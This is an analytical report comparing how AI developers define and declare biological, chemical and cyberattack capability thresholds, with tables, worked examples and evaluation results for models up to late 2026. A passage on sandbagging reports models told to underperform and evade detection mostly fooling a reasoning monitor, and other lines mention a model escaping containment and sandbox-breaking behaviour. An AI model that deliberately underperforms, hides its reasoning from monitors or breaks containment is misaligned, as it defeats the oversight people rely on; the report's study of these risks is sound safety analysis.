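Google handled uncertainty differently. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, it reported that the model had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL). *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google as finding it "possible" that a revision in the following months would reach the CCL. Google had sped up its work on mitigations and was putting its response plan in place.

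Google's approach requires full protections only once a model is shown to be dangerous, and the alert threshold provides a margin for error. Under the rule Anthropic was using that spring, a model as close to a threshold as Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have needed full protections, because its developer could hardly have claimed it was far enough below. Newman and colleagues discuss Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together as models nearing their thresholds. That fairly describes how close each company thought its model was, but Anthropic had turned on the protections for the next level, while Google was still preparing its own.

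The alert also lasted longer than Google's warning suggested it might. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model had more cyber ability than Gemini 3 Pro, which had also reached the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro still fell short of the CCL, according to a passage quoted by the monitoring site ConductAtlas. Google had meanwhile reworded the CCL, so the 2025 and 2026 alerts were for differently worded thresholds. The version of the framework in force for Gemini 2.5 Pro described a large cut in the cost of an attack, and the September 2025 version described added harm on a severe scale.

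### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI's description of Astra is the clearest case of a developer moving from one phrase to a firmer one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cyberattacks. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments.

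OpenAI acted on the weaker phrase at once, pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it ran as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, still described Astra as a model that "may" meet the threshold, and a significant number of projects remained paused. OpenAI also halted some training for two weeks that summer, but it linked the halt to the Hugging Face break-in as well as to Astra, so the halt does not show what "cannot rule out" requires by itself.

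On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it "now" believed Astra met the threshold, and described further evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

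This is stronger evidence than OpenAI had for any of its findings on biology, partly because hacking can be tested more directly. A developer can let a model attack a browser on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works, but it cannot let a novice build a biological weapon to see whether the model helped. For biology it relies on quizzes, expert opinion and harmless laboratory work, so precautionary findings are likely to remain common there even when developers are candid.

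OpenAI's finding that Astra meets the Critical threshold still involves judgment. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and to work "without human intervention". OpenAI's announcement describes successes against a browser and an operating system, and says Astra worked "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser condition than no human intervention. OpenAI first wrote "we now believe Astra meets" the threshold, but by the model's release on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra "our first model to reach" it.

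OpenAI already had many of its controls on internal work in place before the firmer finding. In September it added that it judged its safeguards sufficient for release and planned to give only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities at first. Anyone who inferred the threshold status from the safeguards alone would have seen little change since August.

The biology finding in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is weaker than the cyber one. The card's summary says Astra "reaches" High, but the detailed section says OpenAI is treating it as High as a precaution and that laboratory studies may yet change the conclusion. Astra exceeded OpenAI's guide scores on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy to be useful. On the virology questions it scored 56%, or 63% if refusals count as correct answers, against a guide score of 31%. On the laboratory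 protocols it scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, against a guide score of 54%. Counting refusals this way is also a precaution, since a model that declines to answer may know the answer.

For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used a different standard. No result on its four current tests exceeded the mark, so it concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical. In the same card, it retired two of its three older tests for this level and added three new ones. A "not reached" finding depends heavily on which tests the developer chose.

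### How a cross-company table misleads

If a journalist listed these announcements in a table with a single column for whether the model crossed a threshold, the entries would probably be those in the second column below. The third column shows what the developer actually claimed.

| Model and danger | Crossed? | The developer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, CBRN weapons | Yes | Not yet determined |
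| ChatGPT agent, biology | Yes | No definitive evidence; treated as High |
| gpt-5-thinking, biology | Yes | No definitive evidence; treated as High |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cyberattacks | No | Below the CCL, but past the alert threshold |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology | Yes | "Reaches" High in the summary; treated as High in the detail |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyberattacks | Yes | Meets Critical, with working attacks as evidence |

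Five of the six rows are marked "yes", but only the last is an unqualified finding that the model has the ability. The one "no" is for a model whose developer thought a revised version might reach the threshold within months. The announcements do not support the conclusion a reader would draw from these answers, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were dangerous in 2025 and Google's was not. They also concern different dangers.

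The same distortion would appear if two companies had identical models, each with an estimated 30% chance of being able to help a novice make a known weapon. A company that clears a model only when that chance is below 5% would announce that it is treating the model as High, while one that declares a threshold reached only when the chance is above 90% would announce "not reached". In the table, the more careful company would appear to have the more dangerous model. A count of crossings over time has a similar fault, since it rises when companies become more cautious even if their models stay the same.

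Safeguards show that a company takes a risk seriously, but they don't establish that its model has the dangerous ability. Newman and colleagues call the protections that companies had adopted "an implicit admission that the risks are real", but Anthropic adopted its own while saying that the question of ability was open.

Claims that a model is the "first" to reach a threshold can also be misread. OpenAI called Astra the first model that it was designating Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described this as "the first time any model has posed such a risk", but OpenAI's framework covers only OpenAI's models. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, note that Anthropic's policy has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, so an equally capable Anthropic model would have had no cyber threshold to reach.

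A better table would have one column for the finding and another for the safeguards in force. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, comes close. It lists Google's cyber levels as unreached and adds in the same entry that the model had crossed an alert threshold.

### For and against precautionary declarations

The main argument for declaring a threshold early is that tests cannot show in time whether a model has reached it. OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent, and it released Astra while laboratory studies could still overturn the biology finding. Waiting for proof would have meant either delaying those models or releasing them without the stronger safeguards. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the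 company could not say for sure that the danger was real (Fortune, 2025).

The two possible mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. A developer that wrongly treats a model as dangerous will block legitimate requests from some biologists and security researchers, while one that wrongly clears a model may help someone carry out an attack. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

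Newer models may also be able to hide what they can do. When OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. This is not evidence that the models would underperform unprompted, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe. It therefore strengthens the case for placing the burden of showing safety on the developer.

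The objection is that the label no longer shows how capable a model is. By late 2025 OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach" High in cybersecurity. If every new model gets the label, readers can't use it to tell a model that barely worries its developer from one that can do the task. In biology, OpenAI applied the same precautionary High to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and to Astra in September 2026, so the label doesn't show how much had changed in between. A developer that can always declare a precaution also has less reason to finish the tests that would show whether a model has reached the threshold.

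Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify that a model has crossed a threshold. Safeguards can be equally hard to check. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* argued that a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". If both points hold, outsiders can confirm little about either the model or its protections when a developer applies a precautionary label.

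This objection is a reason to publish more, but it doesn't justify waiting for proof before adding safeguards. A developer can apply safeguards early and still state that the finding is unsettled, give the scores and cut-offs, and say what result would change its mind. OpenAI did most of this in the Astra card, though it left the qualifier out of its summary. When a developer gives only the label, a precautionary "High" is evidence of how the company is managing the model, but weak evidence of what the model can do.

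### Questions to ask of an announcement

1. Does the developer say that the model has the ability, or that it could not show otherwise? Is the wording the same in the summary and in the detailed section?
2. Which model, which danger and which version of the framework does the finding cover?
3. Did the model perform the dangerous task in a test, or did the developer infer the ability from quizzes and expert opinion? How far was the result from the cut-off?
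4. If the finding is "not reached", what did the developer do to draw out the model's full ability, and has it recently changed the tests?
5. Which safeguards did the announcement trigger, and which were already in force?
6. What evidence would lead the developer to confirm or withdraw the finding, and when does it expect to have it?

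## Comparing biological and chemical weapons thresholds

The companies' thresholds match most closely on biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's CB-1, OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift level 1 all describe a model that helps people of limited means cause mass harm with a weapon. Anterola and colleagues found that the three share one general meaning, though they called the agreement "only textual". The definitions still differ on five points, and any of these could cause a model to meet one company's definition but not another's.

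The table quotes only the words that differ. Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its policy, OpenAI's from its April 2025 framework, and Google DeepMind's from the September 2025 edition of its framework. Google DeepMind's 2026 edition describes the people and the harm in the same way.

| | Anthropic, CB-1 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
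| With what weapon | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | "Known" biological or chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, new or known |
| How much help | "Significantly help" them create or obtain the weapon, and deploy it | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create it | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Against which baseline | None stated | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |
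| At what scale of harm | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

### Who gets help and with which weapon

Anthropic and OpenAI define the people a model might help by their training, while Google DeepMind defines them by their resources. A recent biology graduate with little money fits all three definitions. An experienced virologist with a modest laboratory budget fits only Google DeepMind's, and a wealthy amateur fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's but perhaps not Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues map all three thresholds to a novice who follows published methods for a known agent. This mapping fits the least capable attackers, but Google DeepMind's threshold also covers better-equipped ones.

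Google DeepMind's level also covers more kinds of weapon, including nuclear and radiological ones. Since April 2025, OpenAI has listed nuclear and radiological weapons as a research category, which has no High or Critical level. Anthropic's thresholds once covered them too, but now cover only chemical and biological weapons. If a model reached Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift level 1 because of its nuclear knowledge, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have a matching threshold.

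OpenAI combines biological and chemical capability in one category, but its evidence is mostly about biology. It prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. A High finding for "biological and chemical" capability may therefore be weak evidence of what the model can do in chemistry.

Anthropic's definition includes deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's stops at creating one. A model that could guide a novice through growing a known pathogen but gave useless advice on spreading it would meet OpenAI's definition but arguably not Anthropic's. The gap is probably narrower in practice because, according to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's testing follows five stages from the first idea to the release of the agent.

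### How much help and how much harm

None of the companies quantifies how much help a model must give to reach the company's threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 100,000 people with the relevant background, that would be anywhere from 10 people to all 100,000. Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem with CB-1 in its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, writing that "it is hard to be confident" about whether a model passes this threshold. Its policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would settle the question, so Anthropic has to make the case anew in each system card.

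Google DeepMind ties the amount of help to its result. Its threshold depends on additional expected harm, which combines the likelihood of an attack with its size. Suppose a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance would double, and the model would add ten expected deaths a year:

(0.002 − 0.001) × 10,000 = 10

A developer that considered only whether novices could now make the weapon might declare the threshold reached, while one that considered expected harm would still have to decide whether ten deaths a year is "severe", because the definition gives no figure.

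OpenAI gives a figure, but it applies to the whole framework and determines which dangers the company tracks, so a High finding does not mean that OpenAI expects thousands of deaths. Anthropic gives no figure for CB-1. The three phrases in the last row of the table may describe similar disasters, but a reader cannot confirm this from the texts.

### One result under different baselines

The choice of baseline can matter more than any of these words. In a hypothetical trial, novices plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles part of making a weapon. With a new model, 48% produce a workable plan. Other groups attempt the same task with older or more limited tools.

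| Tools for the comparison group | Where this baseline applies | Comparison group's success | Success with the new model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | OpenAI's High | 12% | 48% | 4.0 |
| Today's tools without generative AI | Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds | 16% | 48% | 3.0 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | Anthropic's CB-2 | 24% | 48% | 2.0 |
| Last year's best model | Judgments of marginal risk | 45% | 48% | 1.07 |

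If all the companies regarded a threefold improvement as significant, the new model would, in the same trial, pass under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines and fail under the 2023 baseline.

CB-1 could be read in any of these ways, because it states no baseline. Anthropic's earlier weapons thresholds used "2023-level online resources" as the baseline, which left unclear whether the comparison group could use that year's chatbots. The current policy gives a 2023 baseline only in a footnote to CB-2, and that baseline explicitly includes the best AI models of the time. Anthropic does not say that the footnote also applies to CB-1.

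OpenAI's baseline stays fixed, but Google DeepMind's could rise over time if it means the current world without generative AI, because search engines, laboratory equipment and published research keep improving. If better ordinary tools raised the success rate without generative AI from 16% to 20%, the same model's uplift ratio would fall from 3.0 to 2.4 even though its ability had not changed.

A fixed date, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, is however hard to reproduce in a trial. Researchers can take a chatbot away from participants, but search results now often include AI-written answers, and the web holds years of material that did not exist in 2021. To apply the baseline strictly, researchers would have to restrict the comparison group's tools and web pages. Two trials that both claimed a 2021 baseline could differ in how thoroughly they did this.

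Anthropic says it will acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models already pose much of the same risk. If an argument about marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. This procedure would work better if CB-1 had a stated baseline, because a developer could otherwise use the same argument when deciding whether a model meets that threshold.

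### Novel weapons: CB-2 and Critical

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher threshold, which mainly covers weapons that do not yet exist. The table compares these two thresholds on the same five points.

| | Anthropic, CB-2 (since May 2026) | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A "well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | "An expert", or nobody if the model does the work itself |
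| With what weapon | Novel chemical or biological weapons | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector"; if the model does the work itself, also a "regulated" biological threat |
| How much help | The model can "functionally substitute" for a world-leading specialist, from design to dissemination | It enables the expert to develop the threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle "without human intervention" |
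| Against which baseline | The best AI models of 2023 | None stated |
| At what scale of harm | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Comparable to a new CDC Class A agent; possibly millions of deaths |

OpenAI describes a CDC Class A agent as one that has high mortality and spreads easily. The term comes from a classification by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic's "world-leading specialist" is one of a few hundred people, and the need for their knowledge is now the main barrier to making a new weapon. CB-2 covers a model that would let a team do without such a specialist.

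A model that gave a funded team the design skills it lacked and guided it through to release would probably meet both OpenAI's Critical definition and CB-2. A model that helped a world-leading specialist invent a new pathogen could be Critical without meeting CB-2, because the specialist already had the scarce expertise. A model that designed a new agent but could not help disseminate it might also be Critical without meeting CB-2, which covers the whole process.

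OpenAI's second route to Critical has no direct match in CB-2. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if, when connected to laboratory robots, it could make a known, regulated pathogen from start to finish by itself. Anthropic puts known weapons under CB-1, however little human work is involved. CB-2 explicitly includes chemical weapons, while OpenAI's automated route mentions only biological ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic could also agree that a model had crossed the upper threshold and still respond differently. OpenAI's rule at Critical is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to widen its protections, identify the most worrying paths to such weapons, and share recommendations with policymakers for detecting and responding to them.

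The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework had only one CBRN level. Anterola and colleagues correctly conclude that it had no separate label equivalent to CB-2 or Critical, but its one level could still apply to stronger models. A model that could help a medium-resourced team of trained scientists create a new pathogen would very likely add severe expected harm, and so reach level 1. The drawback is that this model would get the same label as one that could only help a novice with a known agent.

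### Expert trials and a signal set at 2

Before its 2026 policy rewrite, Anthropic ran uplift trials with experts to judge how close its models were to the upper level. It set a ratio of 2 as the signal, meaning that people with the model did twice as well as those without it. The ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later in 2025.

The trials were too small to support such a fine distinction, because one participant's score could decide which side of the line a model fell on. For example, if ten people in each group averaged 30 points without the model and 59 with it, the ratio would be 1.97. If one person in the second group had scored ten points more, that group's average would have been 60 and the ratio exactly 2. Anthropic also did not report the range within which the true value probably lies.

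The increase from 1.82 to 1.97 is also weak evidence that Opus 4.5 was more helpful than Opus 4, because the difference could come from who took part in each trial. Both trials do suggest that the models gave experts substantial help, since both ratios are well above 1.

The signal also measured the danger only indirectly. The upper threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025 concerned substantial uplift to the weapons programmes of "moderately resourced" states, and a doubled score in a short trial does not establish that a model would strengthen a state programme. Anthropic has also since rewritten the threshold. The two ratios therefore cannot show how close Opus 4 or Opus 4.5 would have been to today's CB-2.

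### How CB-2 came to be reworded

In April 2026, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. That month, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that if this wording was taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help to people working on such weapons. But it considered this a "very literal reading" that missed the risks its policy was meant to address. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross the CB-2 threshold and said it would probably revise the text.

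Anthropic reasonably objected to the wording of its own threshold. A model that summarises papers and fixes code could significantly help almost any scientific team, including a dangerous one, and a threshold that many models have already passed cannot identify the ones that need stronger protections. But the finding for Opus 4.7 then relied on what Anthropic had meant by the threshold, and an outside reader who applied the published wording would have reached the opposite conclusion.

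The revision took effect on 26 May 2026 in version 3.3 of the policy. Anthropic said it was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary of the next system card, the company called the change a clarification rather than a substantive revision.

Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace a rare specialist, whereas significant help used to be enough. Suppose a model lets a funded team finish three years of work in one, but the team still needs a leading specialist to design the agent. The old wording would arguably cover this model, but the new wording would not. The new wording does, however, lower the level of harm required. It includes weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old text referred to damage "far beyond" COVID-19.

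In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That description is close to the old definition of CB-2, apart from the scale of damage. A table listing both Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 as "not CB-2" would suggest that they were judged against the same threshold, although it had changed between them.

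### Findings up to November 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were routinely treating their leading models as past the lower threshold but short of the upper one. The table lists several of these findings, and most of those about the lower threshold are precautionary.

| Model | Date | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | CBRN uplift level 1 not reached | No separate level |
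| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | CB-1 | Not CB-2, under the old wording |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Treated as High | OpenAI used its tests to rule out Critical |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Not CB-2, but less clearly than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as CB-1 | Not CB-2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Treated as High | Not treated as Critical |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | CB-1 | Not CB-2 |
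| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | CB-1 | Not CB-2 |

The findings for Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are the same. The Gemini row differs from the others, but it is also the oldest, and Google DeepMind used a different definition and standard of proof.

The evidence for a "not CB-2" finding now comes largely from exercises in which people try to use the models for difficult scientific work. MCNAIR independently reviewed the finding for Claude Mythos 5.1 and concluded that it depended mostly on the model's failures in these exercises. The model fell short on strategic judgment, expert-quality ideas, and technical guidance with the right degree of confidence. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

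Mythos 5.2 went through similar exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the system card on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5.

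The time saved appears to be large. Fifteen eight-hour working days come to 120 hours, 7.5 times the 16 hours in the exercise. That ratio isn't comparable to the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, because it rests on a grader's estimate of time saved, while the 1.97 compares the performance of two groups. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers of only shallow relevance. A model with these faults can speed up a team without replacing its best scientist, which is the distinction the new CB-2 draws.

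The commentator thezvi agreed with the finding but objected that Anthropic had not said which higher result would have changed it. This omission is a serious weakness in the current approach. Anthropic's 2025 signal of 2 was too precise for its trials, but readers could see how close a model had come to it. For Mythos 5.2, readers have more varied evidence but no published mark to compare it with. Feasibility scores of 5 or 6 might be enough to cross CB-2, or Anthropic might wait for a report that a leading specialist could have written.

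CB-1 has more visible effects for users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic offers the same model in two versions. The widely available version, Claude Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5. Researchers can apply for the less restricted version, Mythos 5.2, through a life sciences verification programme. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic considers its safeguards just as robust. Users may therefore find a new model less restrictive even though it is more capable and its CB-1 finding is unchanged.

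## Comparing cyberattack thresholds

The companies' definitions differ much more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has none. OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm the model would add.

### The wording in force

The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 text and Google DeepMind's April 2026 text. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed.

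| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches it | A model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | A model with tools that turns zero-days of every severity into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or that plans and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal | A model that gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale |
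| Basis | Ability | Ability | Harm |
| Baseline | None stated | None stated | A world without generative AI |
| Attacker's skill | None stated | Little needed, since the model does the work | None stated |
| Main consequence | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Safety case before general release; security against theft |

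OpenAI's concern at High is that attackers who no longer need skilled people for each step could launch many more attacks than defenders are used to handling. At this level, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving during large-scale internal use, which it does not require for biology. A model that can hack and work alone for long periods might get around the isolated environments and monitoring that OpenAI uses to contain it. OpenAI would then be less able to track any other danger. The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of this kind.

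Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has never had a finished cyber threshold. Until February 2026, the policy listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as a possible serious risk, but Anthropic had not decided where the threshold lay or which safeguards crossing it would require. Version 3.0 removed the category without settling either question. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic still tests its models' cyber abilities, but that no result would oblige it to add safeguards under the policy. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic does have cyber risk tiers in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

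These texts have changed little since. Anthropic has revised its policy several times since February, but version 3.4, from July, still has no cyber threshold.

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind kept its cyber definition word for word but raised the security it recommends for models that meet it from level 2 to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The same version introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover CBRN weapons and misalignment, but not cyberattacks. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, praised the new levels and the stronger security but criticized the framework for still depending on the company's internal judgment.

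OpenAI's cyber wording also appears unchanged. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it placed Astra at that level under the old text.

### How a model can be High without reaching Google DeepMind's level

Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's level describe roughly the same danger, large-scale attacks on defended targets. They note that a model can meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on ability and Google DeepMind's on harm.

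Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks of a certain type each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly harm is $200 million:

10,000 × 0.02 × $1 million = $200 million

A new model then automates these attacks from start to finish, and criminals double their attempts to 20,000. Defenders meanwhile use similar tools to find and fix their own weaknesses, so that only 1.2% of attacks succeed:

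20,000 × 0.012 × $1 million = $240 million

The model has automated whole attacks, so it meets OpenAI's High threshold if the targets count as reasonably hardened. But it has added only $40 million of harm a year. Google DeepMind does not say how much harm is "severe", though $40 million is far below the $1 billion in damage that California's Senate Bill 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk. If defenders had not adapted and 6% of the easier attacks had succeeded, the model would have added $1 billion of harm a year.

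OpenAI can therefore apply its definition largely by testing the model, while Google DeepMind also has to predict what attackers and defenders will do. Google DeepMind expects defenders to adapt, and cites automated defence and changes in society's behaviour as its reason for not recommending stronger security for models at this level, even though well-resourced states might want to steal them.

A model could also reach Google DeepMind's level without being High if, for example, it made skilled hackers five times as productive but couldn't run an attack by itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* interprets OpenAI's High as requiring automation, and warns that AI may "massively boost humans" before it automates anything. On that reading, the model would not be High, although it could add severe harm. OpenAI's phrase "including by automating" allows a broader reading, in which automation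 is only one way to remove a bottleneck. On either reading, neither company's threshold is stricter in every case.

### OpenAI's Critical and the closest definitions elsewhere

In mid-2026, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a cyber level that matched OpenAI's Critical. Anterola and colleagues concluded that companies could not yet harmonise their thresholds at that level. A model at OpenAI's Critical level would probably also reach Google DeepMind's level 1, but it would get the same label as a much weaker model that had only just reached level 1.

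Other developers do have similar definitions. The table paraphrases the ones that Jackson and colleagues collected from the frameworks in force in 2025.

| Developer and level | What the model does | Whose ability it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, High | Gives meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Someone of low to medium skill |
| Microsoft, Critical | Gives meaningful help with finding and exploiting major flaws, or enables new and effective attacks on hardened targets | A low-skilled person in the first case, a well-resourced expert in the second |
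| Amazon, Critical Capability Threshold | Enables the discovery of valuable new flaws and automates their exploitation | Someone with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Meta, catastrophic outcomes | Automates the takeover of a well-protected corporate network, attacks on popular software through zero-days, or large-scale fraud | No skill level in the outcomes themselves |
| Magic, threshold | Makes finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper, among other routes | A malicious expert; in another route, a talented computer science undergraduate |

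Microsoft's second route to Critical is the closest match to OpenAI's Critical, because both concern new strategies against hardened targets. However, Microsoft describes an expert using the model, while OpenAI describes a model that needs only a goal. Microsoft's first route is closer to OpenAI's High, so a model that helped beginners exploit major flaws could be Critical at Microsoft but only High at OpenAI.

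Meta's zero-day outcome also resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold, but it includes only flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. Amazon's single threshold covers models ranging from one just good enough to help a student to one that works alone.

Security teams have long used "high" and "critical" to rate the severity of individual software flaws, and these ratings can easily be confused with AI developers' thresholds. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Cyber model Critical in November 2026, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. It also mentions 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and 304 critical findings in Linux. Those ratings describe the flaws and would be the same if a person had found them. A model with modest abilities can find a critical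 flaw, so a count of critical findings is not evidence that a model has reached a Critical threshold. Developers have also begun to rate the severity of jailbreaks on a scale with similar words.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated attack

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, two leading models, the same 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Of the two developers, only OpenAI has cyber thresholds. A run counted as complete only if the model finished all 32 steps.

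The published counts of completed runs differ. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports 2 out of 10, while the Institute reports 3 out of 10. For Mythos Preview, the count later rose from 3 to 6 out of 10.

The two counts for GPT-5.5 are consistent with each other. If the model's true success rate were 25%, it would complete exactly two runs out of ten about 28% of the time and exactly three about 25% of the time. Both counts suggest a success rate of roughly a quarter, and the difference between them doesn't show that OpenAI understated its model's ability.

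The gap for Mythos Preview is larger, but chance could still explain it. If the model's true success rate were 45% both times, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The model may also have improved, since a developer can give testers a newer version under the same name. Telling these explanations apart would require more runs and knowing which version the Institute tested each time. The two models performed about equally well on the early counts. The later count suggests that Mythos Preview was stronger, but ten runs each are too few to establish that.

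A count of complete runs also magnifies small differences in reliability. If a model has the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps, and each step is independent, its chance of finishing is that figure multiplied by itself 32 times:

0.96³² ≈ 0.27

0.984³² ≈ 0.60

A model that succeeds at each step 96% of the time would finish roughly three runs in ten, and one that succeeds 98.4% would finish six. In practice the steps differ in difficulty, but a model's completion rate can double without the model learning anything fundamentally new.

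Anterola and colleagues consider this network the best public stand-in for the kind of independent, multi-step ability that cyber thresholds describe. They do not treat its results as an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed, partly because the Institute starts every run with the same access to the network. This makes the results comparable but leaves out the work of getting in. The results are good evidence of how the two models compare, but weaker evidence that either could break into a particular company.

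#### What the frameworks required and what the companies did

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2 of 10 (OpenAI); 3 of 10 (Institute) | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
| Cyber label | Treated as High | None available |
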